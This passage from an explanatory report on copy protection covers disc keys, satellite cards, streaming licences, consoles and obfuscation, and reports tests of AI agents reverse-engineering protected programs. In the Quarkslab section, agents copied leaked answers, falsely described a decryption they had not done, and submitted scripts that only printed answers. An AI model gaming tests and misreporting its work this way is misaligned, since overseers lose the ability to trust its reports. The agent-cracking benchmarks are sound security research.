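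In AACS, each player can work out every other player's key but not its own. If each player instead had only its own key, a disc would have to carry a separately encrypted copy of the media key for each one. AACS allows for about two billion players, so that list would take up 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold.

Suppose there are only eight players, arranged in a tree:

```
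                  1–8
          1–4             5–8
       1–2   3–4       5–6   7–8
       1  2  3  4      5  6  7  8
```

Every position in the tree has a key, and anyone with a key can calculate the keys below it but not those above. Player 3 receives the keys for 4, 1–2 and 5–8, from which it can calculate the keys of all seven other players. It cannot calculate the keys for 3, 3–4, 1–4 or 1–8.

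If attackers publish player 3's device keys, AACS LA encrypts the media key on new discs with key 3:

| Player | Access to key 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Have key 3–4 and calculate key 3 from it |
| 3 | None |
| 4 | Has key 3 |
| 5 to 8 | Have key 1–4, calculate key 3–4 and then key 3 |

A single 16-byte entry would exclude player 3 even if there were a billion other players. To exclude players 3 and 4 together, AACS LA would use key 3–4 instead.

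Excluding players 3 and 6 is harder, because each can calculate the other's key. AACS therefore gives every branch of the tree its own additional set of keys. One entry uses a key that only players 1, 2 and 4 can calculate, and another uses a key that only 5, 7 and 8 can. The system needs an average of 1.28 entries per revoked player.

Players have to store more keys in return. Slides from a 2007 talk at a Chaos Computer Club conference in Germany give the number per player as ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 for N players. Each player stores seven keys if there are eight players, and 497 keys, or about 8 kilobytes, if there are two billion.

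The mathematics of this scheme has held up well. But nobody can change the key block on a disc after it is pressed, so player 3's published keys will always open the older discs.

### The contest of December 2006 to May 2007

AACS faced its first serious test within a year of the first discs going on sale.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2006 | A programmer called muslix64 releases software that decrypts an HD DVD if the user has its title key |
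| January 2007 | Title keys spread online, and the first pirated HD DVD film appears |
| February 11 | A forum user finds a key that works on every disc released so far |
| February 24 | The device keys of WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC, appear online |
| April 6 | WinDVD's owner, Corel, issues an update with new keys |
| May 17 | The company SlySoft updates its copying software to handle discs that exclude the old keys |
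| May 22 | Those discs go on sale |
| May 23 | Someone publishes a new key that opens them |

The attackers obtained the title keys without breaking the encryption. According to muslix64, the keys were in the PC's main memory while a software player was showing the film, and they were not difficult to find.

All copies of a software player shared the same keys, so AACS LA could not exclude only the copy that an attacker had used. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out that AACS LA could have revoked WinDVD at once, but that this would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing new discs. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a Los Angeles Times reporter who called the revocation process "a blunt instrument".

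Customers therefore got an update first. AACS LA said in its announcement that manufacturers could make sure people updated their players before the new discs arrived. Corel warned users that they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs without the free patch. Standalone players were not affected, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

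Contracts also contributed to the delay, because AACS LA had to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, according to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). When the new discs came out, customers who got copies early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked on them.

But SlySoft, based in Antigua, had apparently extracted another player's keys and kept them secret until AACS LA had revoked all the ones it knew about. The new discs could be copied five days before they went on sale. Los Angeles Times' *More DRM woes for Hollywood* (2007) counted this as the fourth program or device whose keys had been extracted. AACS LA could identify and revoke that player too, but that meant waiting another 90 days.

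Later key blocks held for varying lengths of time. In April 2008, attackers got past a new block in five days, and that August they got past another on the day its first disc came out. Keys for two blocks from the autumn of 2008 took about six months to appear publicly, although SlySoft may have had them earlier. AACS LA was still issuing new blocks in 2022.

### What repeated revocation is worth

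AACS LA did not always gain by revoking a player it knew attackers had broken. Suppose an attacker uses one player's keys to post title keys for a few films each week. In Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* (2007), researchers at Princeton University argued that if AACS LA revokes the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep its keys secret and can publish them, exposing every older disc. If AACS LA does nothing, most of the older discs stay protected, but the attacker can open new releases too. The researchers predicted that attackers would post title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

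A companion post, Freedom to Tinker's *AACS*, estimated how much the studios could earn from this contest. Let C be the average time between successful attacks on players, and let L measure how long a disc remains commercially valuable. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of the value of perfect protection equal to roughly

C / (C + L)

The formula follows from a simplified case. If the next attack succeeds after time T, a disc has by then earned a share 1 − e^(−T/L) of what it would earn under perfect protection. If attacks succeed at random times, C apart on average, the average share is C/(C + L).

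When L is 12 weeks, the studios keep 20 percent if an attack succeeds every three weeks and 67 percent if one succeeds every 24 weeks. The post had no good data for either quantity, only a guess that C would be weeks and L months, which would be bad for the studios.

Under the formula, the vendor keeps a smaller share when a product stays valuable for longer. If L is two years, the vendor keeps only 19 percent even when attacks come 24 weeks apart. The formula also assumes a steady supply of new discs that revocation can protect. A developer who delivers one set of AI weights has no new releases to protect unless the customer also wants the next version.

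### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

Some studios added a second system, BD+, to their Blu-ray discs. Each disc carried a small program that ran in a virtual machine inside the player and checked the player for tampering. The studio also deliberately corrupted parts of the film, and the program repaired them during playback. Because the program came with the disc, a studio could change it from one film to the next without waiting for a new key block.

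In July 2007 Richard Doherty, an analyst connected with the BD+ standards board, predicted that BD+ would probably not be breached for ten years. He added that the damage from any breach "would affect one film and one player", according to Audioholics.

BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* reported that, about five months after the BD+ specification came out, SlySoft had a test version of its software that could copy some BD+ discs. Users still had trouble with five films, which made up most of the BD+ titles available.

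bit-tech's *SlySoft breaks BD+ DRM* (2008) reported that SlySoft announced in March 2008 that it had cracked BD+. Slashdot's *Blu-ray BD+ Cracked* put this at eight months after the forecast. SlySoft said its software now worked on every Blu-ray title on the market, but Beyond3D's *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* noted that the newest BD+ film, Hitman, was still fully protected.

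The exception suggests that the design partly worked, since a studio could change the protection and make SlySoft start again. But Doherty was wrong about the damage, because one company's work opened most of the existing BD+ films, and later changes to BD+ could not protect those discs again.

### DirecTV's Black Sunday

The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV had more success because its customers needed a continuous signal. Each subscriber had a smart card, a plastic card with a tiny computer that determined which channels the receiver would unscramble. Pirates learned to reprogram the "H" cards, which DirecTV shipped from late 1996 to early 1999, to unscramble every channel. Much of the trade in hacked cards was in Canada, where DirecTV had no license to operate and selling them was not a crime.

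The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes how the two sides responded to each other:

1. DirecTV broadcast a program that looked for altered code and damaged the software on any card that had it.
2. Pirates made their cards read-only, so that new programs could not reach them.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards that lacked them. Pirates had to add the data by hand or make their cards writable again.
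4. DirecTV repeated this until November 2000, for a total of 63 updates. Pirates eventually realized that the scattered bytes formed a program that could disable their cards on command.

On Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV triggered a program that disabled hacked cards. It wrote an endless loop into a part of each card's memory that can be changed only once, so the damage was permanent. It also overwrote the first eight bytes on the cards with "GAME OVER".

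Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Register reported thousands of cards, and Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* cites both tens of thousands and 100,000. The loss of 100,000 cards is said to have removed 98 percent of the pirates' ability to steal the signal. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* cited a pirate website's estimate that the operation had hit 75 to 80 percent of hacked cards, and quoted a DirecTV spokesman calling it "by far our most successful effort". None of these sources had a reliable way to count illegal cards, but DirecTV and the pirates agreed that the damage was severe.

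On Black Sunday, DirecTV destroyed cards that pirates already had, an apparent exception to the usual limit on revocation. It could do this because a hacked card was useful only in a receiver that was picking up DirecTV's signal, and the same signal carried the attack. A pirate who refused the updates lost the channels. DirecTV could do nothing about a film that someone had already recorded.

The success did not last. Some pirates had connected their receivers to a PC that imitated a card, and this method reportedly kept working. In Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, the operator of a pirate site predicted that one such workaround would last until DirecTV stopped broadcasting the signal for H cards. A DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that countermeasures were "a short-term solution".

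The longer-term solution was to replace every card. According to Widescreen Review, DirecTV began its third replacement nearly eight years after its 1994 launch and described its system as "renewable security". Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported that the company planned to send out more than 15 million cards in six months. The Department of Justice put the cost of developing the new card at more than $25 million and said hackers had compromised all three earlier generations. Once paying customers had the new cards, DirecTV could switch off the old signal, and workarounds that depended on it would also fail.

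### Leaked keys for streaming devices

Streaming services also have to keep supplying licenses, because a device needs a new one for each film. Microsoft's PlayReady is one of the main systems for issuing them. Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* explains that license servers regularly download a list of revoked devices and refuse to give those devices further licenses. This stops the devices from playing newly protected content, but it cannot recall a film that a pirate has already decrypted.

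In 2025 someone leaked PlayReady certificates, which devices use to prove to a license server that they can be trusted. Some were for SL3000, the security level for the highest-quality video, including 4K. The source of the leak is unknown. Microsoft sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns, and Red Hot Cyber noted that this confirmed the certificates were genuine. GitHub removed the SL3000 certificates, but the notice did not mention leaked certificates for the lower SL2000 level, and TorrentFreak reported that those stayed online for the time being. Amazon took action against accounts that used leaked certificates.

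Closing those accounts didn't affect other customers, but revoking a certificate can, because many identical devices may depend on it. The license server can't distinguish a pirate who has copied a television's credentials from a family using that television.

The French broadcaster Canal+ permanently shut down its video-on-demand service on some older set-top boxes and began changing the boxes after Security Explorations, a research company, showed weaknesses in their PlayReady protection. Security Explorations inferred that Canal+ did this to fix the problem. By July 2024 the fix had taken a year and a half and was still incomplete. Owners of the boxes lost the service although they had done nothing wrong.

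On PCs, revocation has the opposite weakness, because an attacker who loses one identity can request another. Researchers found that Microsoft's activation service for PlayReady accepted invented hardware identities and set no apparent limit on how many it would issue.

Widevine, Google's counterpart to PlayReady, is common on Android phones and in web browsers. Its L1 level keeps decryption inside secure hardware. L3 decrypts in ordinary software, and researchers have extracted keys from it more than once. Many services send only standard-definition video to L3 devices. If Google revokes a phone model's L1 keys, owners may still be able to watch, but only at lower quality. That is easier to accept than a blank screen, so a service has less reason to put off revocation.

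### Game consoles

Console makers design the processor, the operating system and the online service, which gives them more control than any PC software vendor has. When a console starts, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on until the game runs. An attacker who breaks an early step can control everything that follows.

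| Console | Launch | First public break | First practical method for ordinary owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | About 4 months, disc drive only | About 6 months, for copied games |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | About 10 months, on early software | About 14 months |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Over 10 years for the apps system, over 12 for the boot hardware | None for pirated games by March 2026 |

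Attackers quickly got copied games to run on the Xbox 360 because they avoided its well-protected processor. They altered the disc drive so that it reported copied games as originals. Running unauthorized programs on the processor took longer, and attackers had no dependable way to do it on many consoles until 2009.

PlayStation 3 owners had less reason to attack their consoles at first, since Sony let them install Linux. In March 2010, two months after a hacker published the first break, Sony announced that it would remove this option. By January 2011, outsiders had recovered private keys that Sony used to sign software, because its signatures repeated a number that should have been random. Sony moved to new keys in later updates. Consoles that stayed on the old software remained vulnerable, but they lost access to Sony's online network.

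The Nintendo Switch's decisive flaw was in the boot ROM of its Nvidia chip. Nintendo could not fix it with an update because a boot ROM cannot be rewritten after manufacture. The company shipped new consoles with corrected chips from mid-2018, but millions of earlier consoles stayed vulnerable.

The Xbox One lasted far longer. At a conference in 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defenses. The attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply as the console starts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the work involved campaigns of roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* said the flaw cannot be patched, but affects only the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

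Microsoft's engineers deserve part of the credit. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) recalled a 2019 talk in which one of them, Tony Chen, described how the team had secured the console. Demand for a crack was also weak, because Microsoft allowed owners to run their own programs in a developer mode and most of the console's exclusive games were available on PC, where pirates could get them more easily. The 12 years are still the best evidence here that a lock can hold for a long time on a device in its owner's hands. Confidential computing for AI relies on similar hardware protections.

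Console makers punish hacking mainly by banning hacked consoles from online services. In November 2009 Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, with press estimates of up to a million. Nintendo can ban a single Switch, because each has its own certificate. A banned console can't play online or use the official store, but it still runs the games its owner has, including pirated ones. A ban can also hurt someone who buys the console second-hand without knowing its history.

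### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, tried to limit cryptocurrency mining on its new GeForce RTX 3060 because Ethereum miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. The card was supposed to detect mining and slow it to about half speed. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the chip, its built-in firmware and the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the card, would stop anyone from removing the limit.

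About a month later, Nvidia released a test driver for developers and accidentally left in internal code that switched off the limiter in some configurations. The driver carried Nvidia's signature, so the handshake offered no protection. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already saved copies, which kept working on the cards they owned. In May, Nvidia began selling a revised RTX 3060 that did not work with the test driver.

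Nvidia also extended the limiter to other models that month. By late summer, mining software could recover about 70 percent of the cards' full speed, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that recovered all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers soon afterwards.

Most vendors of AI weights would be in Nvidia's position in March 2021. They could build a better lock into the next model and refuse to supply that model to a customer who had broken the old lock. But any unprotected copy of the current model that the customer already had would keep running.

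## Controlled tests with human attackers and AI agents

How long a protected game or disc goes uncracked depends on how much people want to crack it as well as on how strong the protection is. In a controlled test, researchers choose the program, the attackers and the time limit. They can also give attackers an unprotected version of the same program and compare the results. Few researchers have done this with people, because skilled attackers are expensive. Since late 2025, several groups have done it with AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools on their own.

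### How rarely researchers measure strength

The survey by De Sutter and colleagues shows that many claims about the strength of obfuscation have little evidence to support them. They narrowed 1,491 candidate papers on obfuscation to 571 and recorded 113 features of each. In 248 of the 571 papers, researchers implemented a way to obfuscate legitimate software rather than malware. The table shows what the researchers measured in those 248 papers.

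| Measurement | Papers (of 248) |
|---|---|
| Cost, such as a larger or slower program | 197 |
| How much the protection hampers analysis | 97 |
| How well it resists attempts to remove it | 40 |
| No measure of strength at all | 92 |

Papers at the most selective conferences and journals did somewhat better, but 9 of 41 still did not measure strength. Only 7 of the 571 papers both introduced a new technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it.

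Researchers who measure the strength of obfuscation often use a formula for code complexity. Suppose an obfuscator pads a 1,000-line program with 9,000 lines that never run. A formula based on length would rate the program ten times as complex, but an attack need not take ten times as long, because an attacker who recognizes the useless lines can skip them.

Tests with people avoid this problem, but most of those in the survey were small. Only three experiments involved professional security experts, and only five papers describe experiments lasting at least a working day. Most of the others used students and short programs with one or two protections, whereas commercial products combine many. De Sutter and colleagues leave open whether such results apply to real attacks.

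*ShieldedCode* (2026) had 12 graduate students and three professionals analyze functions protected with private virtual machines, the same general method Denuvo uses. It reports success rates of 67 percent against the commercial product VMProtect and 58 percent against its competitor Themida, with average times of 3.4 and 3.9 hours. But it also gives a time limit of 30 to 45 minutes per function, so it is unclear what those hours measure.

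### Students and professional attackers

Mariano Ceccato, an Italian software engineering researcher, led several of the more informative experiments. In one series, published in 2014, 74 students tried to understand or alter small Java programs in sessions of up to four hours. Replacing function and variable names with meaningless ones hindered them more than adding misleading branches to the code, a more elaborate technique.

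Ceccato and colleagues later studied professionals as part of ASPIRE, a software protection project funded by the European Union. Six of them attacked three real mobile applications over 30 days. One application had seven protections, one had eight and one had nine, far more than in most other experiments.

ASPIRE also held a public challenge with eight tasks that anyone could attempt. The study covers one attacker from the challenge, who worked on five small programs with one to three protections each. The written reports that Ceccato and colleagues analyzed reveal a great deal about the attackers' methods, but the study had too few attackers and programs to calculate a typical time to break a given protection.

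*A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025) reports that professional testers seldom try to restore a program's original code and instead look for a way around the protection. A protection's strength also depends heavily on which tools attackers have. In one set of experiments, a common emulator could not correctly run programs that had anti-debugging protection, and a tool for recording program behavior could not handle the large recordings until someone adapted it. A protection that is strong only because a tool is missing can become weak as soon as someone publishes that tool, as happened to Denuvo with the hypervisor bypass.

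### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests test white-box cryptography. Designers post the source code of a program with a secret key hidden inside it, and attackers try to extract the key. Each edition runs for several months, and participants can remain anonymous.

| Year | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher | Attackers broke all 94 entries. Thirteen lasted more than a day, and the best lasted 28 days |
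| 2019 | The same | Some entries were unbroken at the end |
| 2021 | Sign messages with ECDSA, a standard signature method | Attackers broke all 97 entries, each within 35 hours |

The 2017 result slightly understates the technique's strength, because 37 of the entries were ordinary AES programs with no white-box protection. One fully automated attack broke 50 entries. The designer's skill made a large difference. In WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge*, Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg scored 406 points, more than five times the runner-up's score. They won again in 2019, with more than four times the runner-up's score on the WhibOx scoreboard, but other researchers later broke the three winning entries from that year.

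Attackers in these contests get the source code, an advantage they lack against commercial products. The WhibOx organizers note that some companies use their own designs and rely on keeping the techniques secret. Those designs may last longer than contest entries, but outsiders can't check.

*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) suggests replacing each white-box program before attackers can finish breaking it. If an attack takes 35 hours, for example, the vendor could send a new version with a new key every day. This could protect a service that constantly sends new data, but it would do little to protect a large encrypted file that stays on the customer's disk, because the file's original key would still open it.

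### Vendor contests that nobody won

Some vendors have offered prizes for breaking their own products. In 2017 the German dongle maker Wibu-Systems offered 50,000 euros to anyone who could defeat one of its protections within a few weeks, and nobody did.

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a protection is strong. Crackers sometimes needed months to break Denuvo on one game, so a protection could survive a contest and still fail soon afterwards. The prize may also be too small. If an expert who normally earns 1,000 euros a day sees a 10 percent chance of winning 50,000 euros, the expected prize is 5,000 euros, which justifies only five days of work. Someone who already knows how to break the product may earn more by keeping the method secret. The number of people who register is also a poor measure of how many made a serious attempt.

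WhibOx gives better evidence because its organizers are not selling the entries and the same attackers try many designs. When they break 96 entries and one remains, people who can break such designs have at least tried to break that one.

### Reverse engineering with an AI assistant

Reverse engineering, or working out how a program works without its source code, is usually the slowest part of an attack. Researchers at EURECOM (a French research school), Arizona State University and the University of Padua tested how much a language model helps people do it. Each of the 48 participants, half of whom called themselves experts and half novices, analyzed one program with a model's help and another without. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work.

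The model roughly doubled the novices' rate of understanding, which brought them level with experts. Experts showed no statistically significant speedup overall. They recognized standard algorithms two to three times faster, but often spent the time they saved on unfamiliar parts of the program. In about 20 percent of sessions, participants followed a false lead from the model, such as a nonexistent flaw, which made some of them take up to twice as long.

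By October 2026, several of the same researchers had tested AI agents instead of people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the two programs to nine models, each running as an agent, and scored the models' written explanations out of seven.

| Analyst | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
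| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three best models averaged about 11 minutes per program. The best humans took 75 minutes for the first program and 47 for the second. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so an attacker with enough hardware can run it without a company monitoring or refusing the requests.

Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored only 3.2 on the first program when it had to request code piece by piece. Its score rose to 6.8 when the researchers gave it a readable reconstruction of the whole program at once, so the lower score partly reflected difficulty using the tools rather than a lack of ability.

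Doria and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two small programs and did not let the agents run them. Both programs were already public, so some models may have seen the source code in training. Larger programs would also be harder for agents, because the best ones read almost everything once and kept it in their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at one time. Among 4,000 real programs, the reconstructed code of 1.9 percent of Linux system programs and 39.1 percent of Windows applications filled even a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text). An agent working on those programs would have to take notes and choose what to read.

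### Agents in hacking contests

Many other tests of AI agents use challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which players analyze a program to recover a secret text called the flag. Success is easy to check, and some of the programs use the same kinds of protection as commercial software.

For *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three agents in December 2025 on 24 such programs from contests held that year. Each agent had up to three attempts at each program. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 15, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1 solved 14. Only three programs went unsolved by every agent. Successful runs took between one minute and a little over four hours. The researchers don't report costs.

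Agents did surprisingly well against private virtual machines, solving six of the eight programs that used one by writing their own software to interpret the unfamiliar instructions. These virtual machines were miniature versions of what Denuvo uses, so the result shows that agents can handle the basic technique, but not that they can handle it at thousands of protected places in a large game.

AI agents also did well without a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into something close to readable source code. Claude Code solved 17 programs without one and 15 with one. Vendors may therefore gain little by focusing on confusing decompilers.

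Three kinds of protection still caused trouble:

- One program reliably prevented the agents from observing it while it ran, and none of them found a way around this. No human team in the original contest had solved it either.
- Another used a common format but had secretly changed the meaning of its instructions. The agents kept assuming the standard meaning, while some human teams compared the program with its public source code and found the change.
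- Decoy functions and misleading constants persuaded some agents that they had identified the algorithm, and they then ignored evidence that they were wrong.

Working longer helped with some of the difficult programs. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved three that neither of the other agents could, spending more than two hours on each of two of them. Nishizaka and colleagues warn that three attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, that the programs are small compared with real software, and that solutions to some of them may have been in the training data.

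*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the last problem by using newly written programs. Its 432 challenges cover 48 encryption algorithms, each with the key hidden in three ways and each version compiled at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models tested, recovered the flag in 59 percent of the challenges within three attempts. Its average score, including partial credit, was 64 out of 100.

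A team of three human experts scored 92 on 48 programs from the hardest level. The human lead is probably larger than the gap between those two scores, since the model's average includes easier programs. But the experts had up to two hours per program, while each model attempt ended after 30 steps or 600,000 tokens. The model results also depended on the agent software. On the 48 hardest challenges, GPT-5.4 recovered 27 percent of the flags in a single attempt with the researchers' own software and 40 percent with Codex.

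The protection was mild, mainly compiler optimization and disguised constants. Chen and colleagues did not test professional obfuscators, which often make programs too long for a model's context window. GPT-5.4 declined to help on safety grounds in 9 of 1,041 attempts.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT models on 88 older contest challenges. The models solved between 45 and 62 percent of them, at $0.86 to $2.87 per solved challenge. About 85 percent of the successes came within five minutes.

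Larger budgets helped the agents only a little. Claude Opus 4.7 had run out of budget on 28 challenges and solved 14 percent of them when given more. GPT-5 solved 10 percent of the 29 on which it had run out. The agents usually failed because they had not understood the program's central logic, and more time did not change that.

Memorization also inflated some of the scores. Models could produce flags from picoCTF, one of the two challenge collections, after reading only the description. Opus 4.7 solved 48 percent of the other collection with standard instructions, and Benkraouda and colleagues found little sign of memorization there.

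### Agents against obfuscators

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test of obfuscation. Elastic's researchers wrote a short program that checks a password, protected it in 21 ways with an academic obfuscator called Tigress, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password. Two attempts stalled for technical reasons, leaving 20 results, including one for the unprotected version.

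| Protection | Solved | Approximate cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 | $0.47 to $6 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 | $1 to $5 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 | $2 to $6 |

Elastic spent about $70 in total and recovered the password eight times, or about $9 per success, including failures. The most effective single protection technique generated the program's real instructions only while the program was running. The agent could not run the program, so it had to work out those instructions by reading the code.

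Elastic then applied the strongest settings to six protected versions that Claude had already solved, and Claude solved all six again. The largest cost increase was from $1.47 to $6.60, for an attempt that took 35 minutes instead of eight. Adding different kinds of protection was therefore much more useful than strengthening one that the agent could already defeat.

The researchers also used Claude to design protections against its own attacks. One scattered the password check among 3,000 similar functions. Claude broke the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, but failed on an improved version after 46 minutes and $8.83. Another hid the check behind 100,000 layers of encryption. Running the program removes these layers in a twentieth of a second, but Claude had to reproduce that work without running it, and so reached the $10 spending limit.

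That last result depends heavily on a rule that no real attacker would follow. Elastic Security Labs calls the advantage short-term for this reason, and adds that a skilled human would quickly see through another of its designs, which used a harmless decoy program. The experiment was also limited to one tiny program, and a second copy of Claude stopped attempts it judged hopeless. The researchers thought that Claude might have solved some of the harder versions with more money and a little guidance.

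Quarkslab, a security company that develops obfuscation, let its agents run code. It asked Claude Opus 4.6, and later Opus 5, to recover the text hidden in a series of protected programs. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average, so Quarkslab set a limit of 80 minutes. It counted the defense as successful if the agent ran out of time, gave up or settled on a wrong answer.

The agents found the part of the program that decoded the text and either reproduced it or ran it on its own, without ever undoing the obfuscation. De Sutter describes the same preference among professional testers. To counter this approach, Quarkslab proposes making the decoding depend on many small measurements of the computer, so that a program running in the wrong environment produces a believable wrong answer. Denuvo's tickets use a similar idea, and the hypervisor bypass defeated them by falsifying the measurements.

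Quarkslab is unusually open about the problems in its tests of AI agents. In one test, someone had left the answers in the agent's workspace, and the agent copied them and described a decryption it had not carried out. In another, an agent took the secret from a server running on the same computer instead of analyzing the app. Some agents submitted scripts that only printed the answer. Quarkslab gives no overall success rate, and these problems would have made one hard to trust.

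They also show how an attacker might use an agent in practice. A researcher measuring obfuscation has to discard a run in which the agent finds the key in an unprotected folder, but a thief would count that run as a success.

### Tests by companies that sell protection

Thales, the dongle maker, reports a far more favorable result for its own software protection in *AI Vulnerability Detection Neutralized* (Bear, 2026). The company planted ten security flaws in a small Windows program and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find them. In the unprotected version, the agent found eight in just over three minutes, using 342,000 tokens. In the protected version, it found none in 6 hours and 43 minutes, used 332 million tokens and recommended stopping.

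The difference is too large to dismiss, and Thales gave the agent the extra analysis tools it requested. But Thales chose the program, supplied the protection and reported only one session for each version. The agent also worked without human guidance, so the test does not show what an expert could do with the same model. Finding flaws is also different from defeating a license, because an attacker could get the program to run without permission without finding any of the ten flaws.

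Bear attributes the result largely to the failure of the decompilers. But Nishizaka and colleagues' agents did well without a decompiler, so the other layers, including encryption of the program file and code that resists observation, may have contributed more.

Verimatrix, which sells protection for streaming video, first asked an AI model to attack one of the company's products. The model found no way in, even with human guidance. The company then built a deliberately weaker system and gave the model recorded network traffic, parts of the code and a description of the known weaknesses.

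In Verimatrix's test, an AI model worked out how the system decrypted its keys only after about 25 corrections from two engineers with a combined 35 years of experience. Using the model cost tens of dollars. Verimatrix concludes that AI speeds up experts but doesn't replace them. That is plausible for this test, but the engineers already knew the answer, so they could correct mistakes that an outside expert might have missed. The company did not name the model, so the result is hard to compare with others.

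Both companies benefit if customers believe that ordinary software is now easy to attack and that good protection still works. Their results show that strong commercial protection can defeat a particular agent on a particular occasion, but not how often it would.

### Attack costs in late 2026

The models in these tests went out of date quickly. Nishizaka and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Doria and colleagues published results for Opus 4.8 ten months later. By December 2026, developers had released models stronger than any of those tested. An agent's failure in April, such as Elastic's zero out of seven, is therefore poor evidence that the same protection would stop an agent now.

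However, newer models are not always better at this work. In the Reveree tests, Opus 4.7 solved 62 percent of challenges, up from 52 percent for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.4 solved fewer than the older GPT-5. Simple extrapolation from the 2025 results therefore can't establish today's success rate.

An attacker should now expect to spend minutes and a few dollars to crack a small program with little or no protection. One or two standard obfuscation techniques may raise the cost to about $10, including failed attempts. The cost of cracking heavily layered commercial protection is not reliably known, because most published figures are what researchers spent before giving up.

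Even a large increase in cost may not deter someone who wants a valuable secret. Thales emphasizes that its protection raised token use 970-fold. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the failed session would have cost $332, compared with 34 cents for the successful one. At $5 per million, the failed session would have cost $1,660. Either amount would be a serious obstacle for someone scanning thousands of programs, but a minor expense for someone interested in only one.

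An attacker can also run many attempts at once. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds one time in 20, then 60 independent attempts cost $600 and have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of producing at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because an agent that lacks an essential insight tends to fail for the same reason each time. The Reveree tests suggest this, since larger budgets helped only a little. A human expert who can supply the missing insight may help more than another hundred attempts.

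AI agents may change the supply of cracking labor more than its price. Denuvo held from 2020 to 2025 partly because only one or two people were working to break it. Agents can work in parallel and overnight, so once they can crack such a product, a shortage of human crackers will no longer protect it. None of these experiments shows that agents can yet crack a large commercial game.

Most of the tests had a simpler goal, to recover one secret from a program that contained everything needed to produce it. This is closer to extracting the key to an encrypted file of model weights. The attacker does not have to repair the vendor's program and can discard it after extracting the key.

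## What protection earns and what breaking it costs

An attack that takes one person a few months can cost a publisher millions. The most detailed estimate of that loss comes from William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, who also found that price and reviews did not predict how quickly crackers would break a Denuvo game. His study covers 86 games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

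### Volckmann's 86 games

Publishers rarely release sales figures. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that Volckmann instead estimated changes in weekly sales from two public numbers, the count of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players. If a game gets 1,000 new reviews one week and 800 the next, its sales have probably fallen by about a fifth.

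Sales of most games fall after launch whether or not anyone cracks them. Volckmann used the unpredictability of crack dates to separate the effect of a crack from this decline. If luck determines which games crackers break in the third week, the games still protected that week show roughly what the cracked ones would have earned otherwise. According to TechSpot, the timing looked random among games that interested cracking groups, and neither genre nor popularity predicted it.

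A crack reduced revenue by about 19 percent in each following week. The total loss therefore depended on how much of its revenue the game had already earned. App2Top gives these estimates, compared with a game whose protection stayed intact:

| Time of crack | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Almost none |

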